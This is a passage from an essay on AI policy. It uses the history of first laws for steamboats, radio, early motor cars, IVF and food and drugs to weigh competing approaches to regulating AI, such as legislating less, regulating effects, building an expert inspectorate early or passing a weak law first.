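*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) presents the elevator's history as a cautionary tale. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854 by having an assistant cut the rope that held him up. People stayed nervous, and legislatures later passed many rules. In many states, nobody under eighteen could operate an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

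These rules are funny, which is probably why they get retold. In a footnote, Dickinson mentions that other statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. Those rules addressed obvious causes of fatal elevator accidents, and hardly anyone retells them. He doesn't compare accident rates under the two kinds of rules, so we can't tell from his history which kind was more typical.

The same problem affects the better-known cases. Historians write about the 1838 steamboat law and the 1912 radio law partly because they failed in interesting ways. Nobody has listed every first law for a new technology and counted the symbolic ones. A fair count would also have to define "first". The 1910 Act, which put radios on passenger ships, was a partial success, so early American radio law looks more effective if the count starts there than if it starts with the 1912 licensing law, under which the official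 in charge could not refuse a licence.

So "often" can't mean much more than "several times". But the argument doesn't depend on its first premise. If certain defects make laws fail, the warning applies to any AI law that has them, however common they were in other first laws.

### The Red Flag Act in arguments about AI

Britain's Red Flag Act is the most famous early technology law, and people draw different lessons from it. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an essay by the researcher Bronwyn Howell, uses it to argue against rushing to regulate generative AI. Howell starts from a psychological finding that people faced with a hard problem often solve a more familiar one instead, without noticing. In her view, legislators did this when they treated road engines like horses, and are doing it again by treating chatbots like older, more predictable software. She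 says the red flag laws failed in three ways.

One claim about the Locomotive Acts is that they kept the public from travelling faster. This is true of motor cars in the early 1890s but hardly true of 1865, when most engines hauled loads at walking pace and their owners wanted the new law because it ended the daytime bans. The 1861 Act had even helped the technology. *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982) reports that road steamers multiplied faster after it passed, because they now had legal recognition and their owners no longer paid discriminatory tolls.

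Howell also argues that Parliament guarded against runaway vehicles, although an engine is much less likely than a horse to escape its driver. But MPs were largely worried about the horses. The passage of the Act that she quotes requires the man on foot to warn riders and help horses past.

Her third claim is that people who had only seen engines behind a flag did not get out of the way in time once the rules ended, so "many more people were harmed". She gives no figures. People in 1896 already shared the roads with bicycles and galloping horses, and the first regulations limited cars to 12 mph. One death resembles what she describes, but it happened before the new law came into force. In August 1896, a car giving demonstration rides at Crystal Palace in London hit and killed a pedestrian, Bridget Driscoll, who reportedly seemed bewildered by it.

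Kyprianou, a law student writing about self-driving cars, uses the same Act to warn about old industries that lobby against new ones. One of his sources is a 2015 newspaper column, *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, which says the Act followed "intense lobbying" by carriage operators and railways. Keith Lindsey cites the column for the same claim in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. The parliamentary debates of 1865 give the claim little support.

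Lindsey is more careful about the damage to British car making. He repeats the common view that the Act made Britain lose its early lead, but says in a footnote that he won't try to prove it because his argument depends only on people having long believed it.

Agnew asks whether the Act was a sensible precaution or an obstacle to progress. It was probably a sensible precaution for farm engines in 1865 and an obstacle for cars thirty years later. This supports a narrower version of Howell's main idea. Parliament's definition of an engine turned out to cover light cars, which nobody had foreseen. Legislators could repeat the mistake by defining AI so broadly that rules for chatbots also cover some later, safer kind of program. We can learn much less from the Act about rules that do too little, because it restricted drivers very tightly.

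### A first law that lasted

Successful first laws are harder to find because few people write about them. One is Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. In *Modernising fertility law* (2023), the regulator the Act created, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, calls it the first law of its kind in the world.

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in 1978. Public unease prompted an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Her 1984 report recommended an independent body to oversee clinics and embryo research, and a voluntary licensing authority filled that role until Parliament passed a law, according to the Science Museum's *IVF regulation ensuring safe and ethical treatment*. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* notes that the law came twelve years after the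 first birth, and that Parliament didn't thoroughly revise it for another eighteen.

The 1990 Act had from the start most of what American radio and steamboat law gained only at the second or third attempt. It banned creating an embryo outside the body without a licence, and it set up an authority that could inspect clinics and revoke their licences. Researchers could not keep an embryo for more than 14 days, a limit inspectors can check against a laboratory's records. Breaches carried prison terms of up to ten years, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

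The treatment spread anyway, from just over 6,000 IVF patients in 1991 to nearly 52,000 in 2021, according to Progress Educational Trust. In 2023 the authority's chair, Julia Chain, said that much of the law had "stood the test of time remarkably well" (ITV News, *Call for sperm and egg donors to be identifiable after the birth*, 2023).

Even so, she was asking Parliament to change it. She called the power to suspend or remove a licence "too slow and blunt". If a clinic's only fault is careless record-keeping, closing it would hurt its patients more than the fault does, so a regulator with no smaller penalty may do nothing. Today's Family Lawyer's *‘Now is the time for change’ on fertility law, says HFEA* reports that the authority therefore asked for the power to impose fines. HFEA's *Fertility law needs modernising says UK regulator* sets out its proposal to let Parliament approve major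 new techniques by regulation, without reopening the Act each time. A former chairwoman told the House of Lords in June 2026 that Parliament had still updated the Act by statute only once (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

It's also hard to say how much harm the Act has prevented. In HFEA's *The role of the regulator UK perspectives*, the authority's chair complained that she could find no words about patient safety in the Act. Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* argues that the authority's main purpose is to maintain respect for the human embryo, and that protecting patients is an addition. On that view the law is partly symbolic, because people value it for what it expresses. But it also controls what clinics and laboratories do, which a merely symbolic law would not.

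One success doesn't show that good first laws are common, and this one had unusual advantages. Parliament could learn from a long inquiry and several years of voluntary licensing, whereas California passed SB 53 less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Still, the Act fits the second premise well. It had few of the usual defects of first laws, apart from being hard to revise, and it has governed its technology for more than three decades.

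### Better rules or better machines

Later laws usually arrived alongside better machines and richer industries, so people may credit the laws for safety improvements that engineers made. These causes are hardest to separate in aviation, but steamboat explosions were also becoming rarer before the 1852 Act.

American radio is a better test because the government's legal power over stations changed much faster than the equipment, so no invention explains both changes in how stations behaved. Stations strayed from their channels within months of the Attorney General's opinion in 1926, and returned within weeks once a commission could refuse them licences.

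In 1906, amid public anger over the conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants that Upton Sinclair described in his novel *The Jungle*, the US Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act. The meat law put federal inspectors into the plants. The drug law mostly required accurate labels, as Lindsey describes, and drug makers did not have to show that a medicine was safe or worked. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the drug law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure, so a seller could still advertise a cure for cancer if he described the contents accurately. Congress banned such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to cheat people.

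The two laws came from the same Congress in the same year, so their different designs probably explain part of the difference in results. The industries' interests probably explain some of it too. The largest meatpackers came to support inspection because it restored their customers' confidence and taxpayers paid for it, while sellers of fake cures had nothing to gain from being inspected.

Hindsight is another reason for caution about the second premise, since any defect looks obvious once a law has failed. Some people did see the problems early, as the Earl of Carnarvon did with the Red Flag bill. But the fertility law shows that a law can have a serious defect and still achieve most of its purpose.

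### What is different about AI

AI changes faster than boilers did. In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, says that slow change used to give governments a "time buffer". The spindle, an early industrial machine, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. AI's speed strengthens the warning for any rule with a fixed number in it. Britain's 20 mph limit took decades to become absurd, but a compute threshold can go out of date in two years. But legislators are also reacting faster. California officials proposed strengthening SB 53 within a year of its taking effect, while Congress took fourteen years to replace the steamboat law of 1838.

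AI companies also hold most of the knowledge about their models. This was partly true of steamboat builders, but an outsider with a pump could test a boiler. Nobody outside an AI company can run a comparable test on an unreleased model without the company's help.

Technology that crosses borders is a familiar problem for regulators, and AI makes it worse. Governments responded to aeroplanes and radio signals with treaties and shared channels. An aeroplane eventually has to land, and an official can then ground it. But once someone has copied a model's weights to computers in ten countries, no single government can recall them.

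The most serious difference is how large the first disaster could be. American steamboat law improved after the *Henry Clay* and again after the *Sultana*, and ship radio law improved after the *Titanic*. If the first great AI accident killed millions of people, a better law afterwards would come too late for them. The warning still holds, but a symbolic first law would be much more dangerous for AI. Smaller accidents may come first. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and still led to a lawsuit and several bills, but nobody can count on every early accident being so mild.

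Other differences make the regulator's job easier. The radio commission dealt with hundreds of stations, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. These companies' computers keep detailed records, and the companies care more about their reputations than the owner of a single ageing steamboat did. A weak rule might therefore change their behaviour more than it would have changed his. The evidence from SB 53's first year is mixed, since OpenAI published its framework but may not have followed it.

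### Legislate less

People who agree that early laws often fail still draw different conclusions. Dickinson would pass fewer of them. He thinks new technologies tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that legislators can't gather the scattered knowledge needed to write good rules. General law already covers most of the harm. For example, ordinary defamation law applies if a maker learns that its chatbot is spreading a damaging falsehood about someone and does nothing. When nobody can trace the exact fault in a complex system, courts can presume carelessness if that kind of accident rarely happens without it.

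His main example of a statute that went wrong is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into sensitive computers, then in 1996 extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. Courts disagreed for years about whether people who had access to a computer committed a crime by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question in 2021, ruling for a police officer who had looked up a number plate for private reasons.

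In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) accept that new, systemic risks may need temporary statutes. They suggest sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and sunrise clauses, which delay a law until a condition is met, such as officials being able to enforce it.

Congress tried something close to Dickinson's presumption of carelessness for steamboats in 1838, but few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't pay. An AI company could likewise go bankrupt long before it finished paying for a $1 trillion catastrophe. Liability for ordinary software also remains poorly defined, according to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, because private contracts and settlements decide most disputes. The paper quotes two legal scholars who found that no court had yet held a software engineer professionally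 negligent for failing to write reasonably secure software.

### Regulate effects

In the Brookings essay, Wheeler calls for new rules on what AI does to people. He compares regulating the technology to regulating the wind instead of stormproofing houses. By his account, governments regulated the effects of railways, such as rates and worker safety, but left the tracks and switches alone. For AI, he focuses on monopoly and jobs. He thinks every part of government will have to help oversee AI because it will be used almost everywhere.

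Some early safety laws protected people by regulating equipment. In 1893 Congress required trains to have automatic couplers and power brakes, because railwaymen were losing fingers and being killed when they joined wagons by hand. The steamboat law of 1852 protected passengers by setting a minimum water level in the boiler.

Rules about effects work best when harm is frequent enough to measure. A regulator can count injured railwaymen every year to see whether a rule is helping, but can't measure progress this way against a catastrophe that has never happened. In 2019, Wheeler could also treat machines that threaten human existence as a distant fear, but many AI researchers now take that risk seriously.

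### Build an expert inspectorate early

Lindsey sees the steamboat laws as slow progress toward the right kind of regulation. He argues that regulation of a new technology succeeds only when it has technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. He wants companies to show that their technology is safe before it causes harm, and points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. Its resident inspectors have offices inside nuclear plants but report to independent regional administrators, so they can learn how a plant works without answering to its owner.

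The dates only partly support him. Steamboat explosions fell sharply in 1853, eighteen years before Congress created the central service, so the local inspectors and their pressure test probably deserve more of the credit than the service does. An AI inspectorate set up before anyone has a good test for dangerous models could only be able to give opinions, as the inspectors of 1838 did.

Inspectors can also grow too close to the companies they inspect. Lindsey himself says this remained a concern in meatpacking, where federal inspection also put smaller firms at a disadvantage. Dickinson, by contrast, argues that officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) become too cautious. If the agency approves a harmful drug, people blame it, but if it delays a good one, nobody can name the patients who would have lived.

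### Pass a weak law first

Defenders of modest first laws often argue that they create records and offices that a stronger law can use later. The 1906 drug law is a good example. In 1937 a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had not tested it for safety and had no legal duty to. But the 1906 law's labelling rules gave the FDA a reason to seize the medicine, because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it didn't. The agency already had inspectors across the country, and they tracked down most of the remaining supply. In 1938 Congress required makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

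That took 32 years and a mass poisoning. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because businesses adapt to them and people build careers on compliance, so even a bad law stays in force. They add that if a government requires audits or disclosures without paying for people who can evaluate them, it gets only "the appearance of oversight". Their example is the environmental impact statement, which American law requires for many federal projects. A single statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and government auditors found little information about whether the process is worth it.

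A weak law is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it leaves behind staff and usable information. The 1906 law left inspectors, while Norway's housemaid law of 1948 left almost nothing officials could use. CSIS describes a more recent federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, which many companies joined, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful. CSIS contrasts this with airlines, which share safety reports through Mitre, a non-profit research organisation that keeps the reports anonymous, so they don't have to disclose their mistakes directly to a regulator or a rival. It credits this system with significantly improving safety.

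SB 53 at least gives California an office that receives incident reports, though it may not receive many.

### Facts and the cost of a mistake

Some of this disagreement is about facts we can check. Dickinson expects courts to adapt existing law in time. California's suit against OpenAI will test that, if the suit ends before the next serious accident. Lindsey's plan depends on whether a government can hire enough people who understand the models. The case for a weak first law depends on whether it leads to a strong one sooner or makes legislators think they have finished. Researchers could study that by comparing states that passed modest AI laws with states that waited.

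People may also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Suppose a licensing rule would cost the public $3 billion a year in delayed products and cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident by a fifth. If that chance is 1 per cent, the rule prevents an average of $1 billion of damage a year, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 5 per cent, the rule prevents an average of $5 billion a year and is worth having. Two people who agree about the history of steamboats and the effects of the rule could therefore still disagree about whether to pass it, because they estimate the chance of an accident differently.

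Old accident records can't be used to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. Congress could count exploded boilers when it rewrote the steamboat law in 1852, but nobody has a comparable count of AI catastrophes. Legislators can also repeal a bad law, even if it takes decades, but they can't undo an accident that kills millions of people. Dickinson could reply that it is also impossible to undo the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment that AI would have found, and that nobody will ever know who those patients were.
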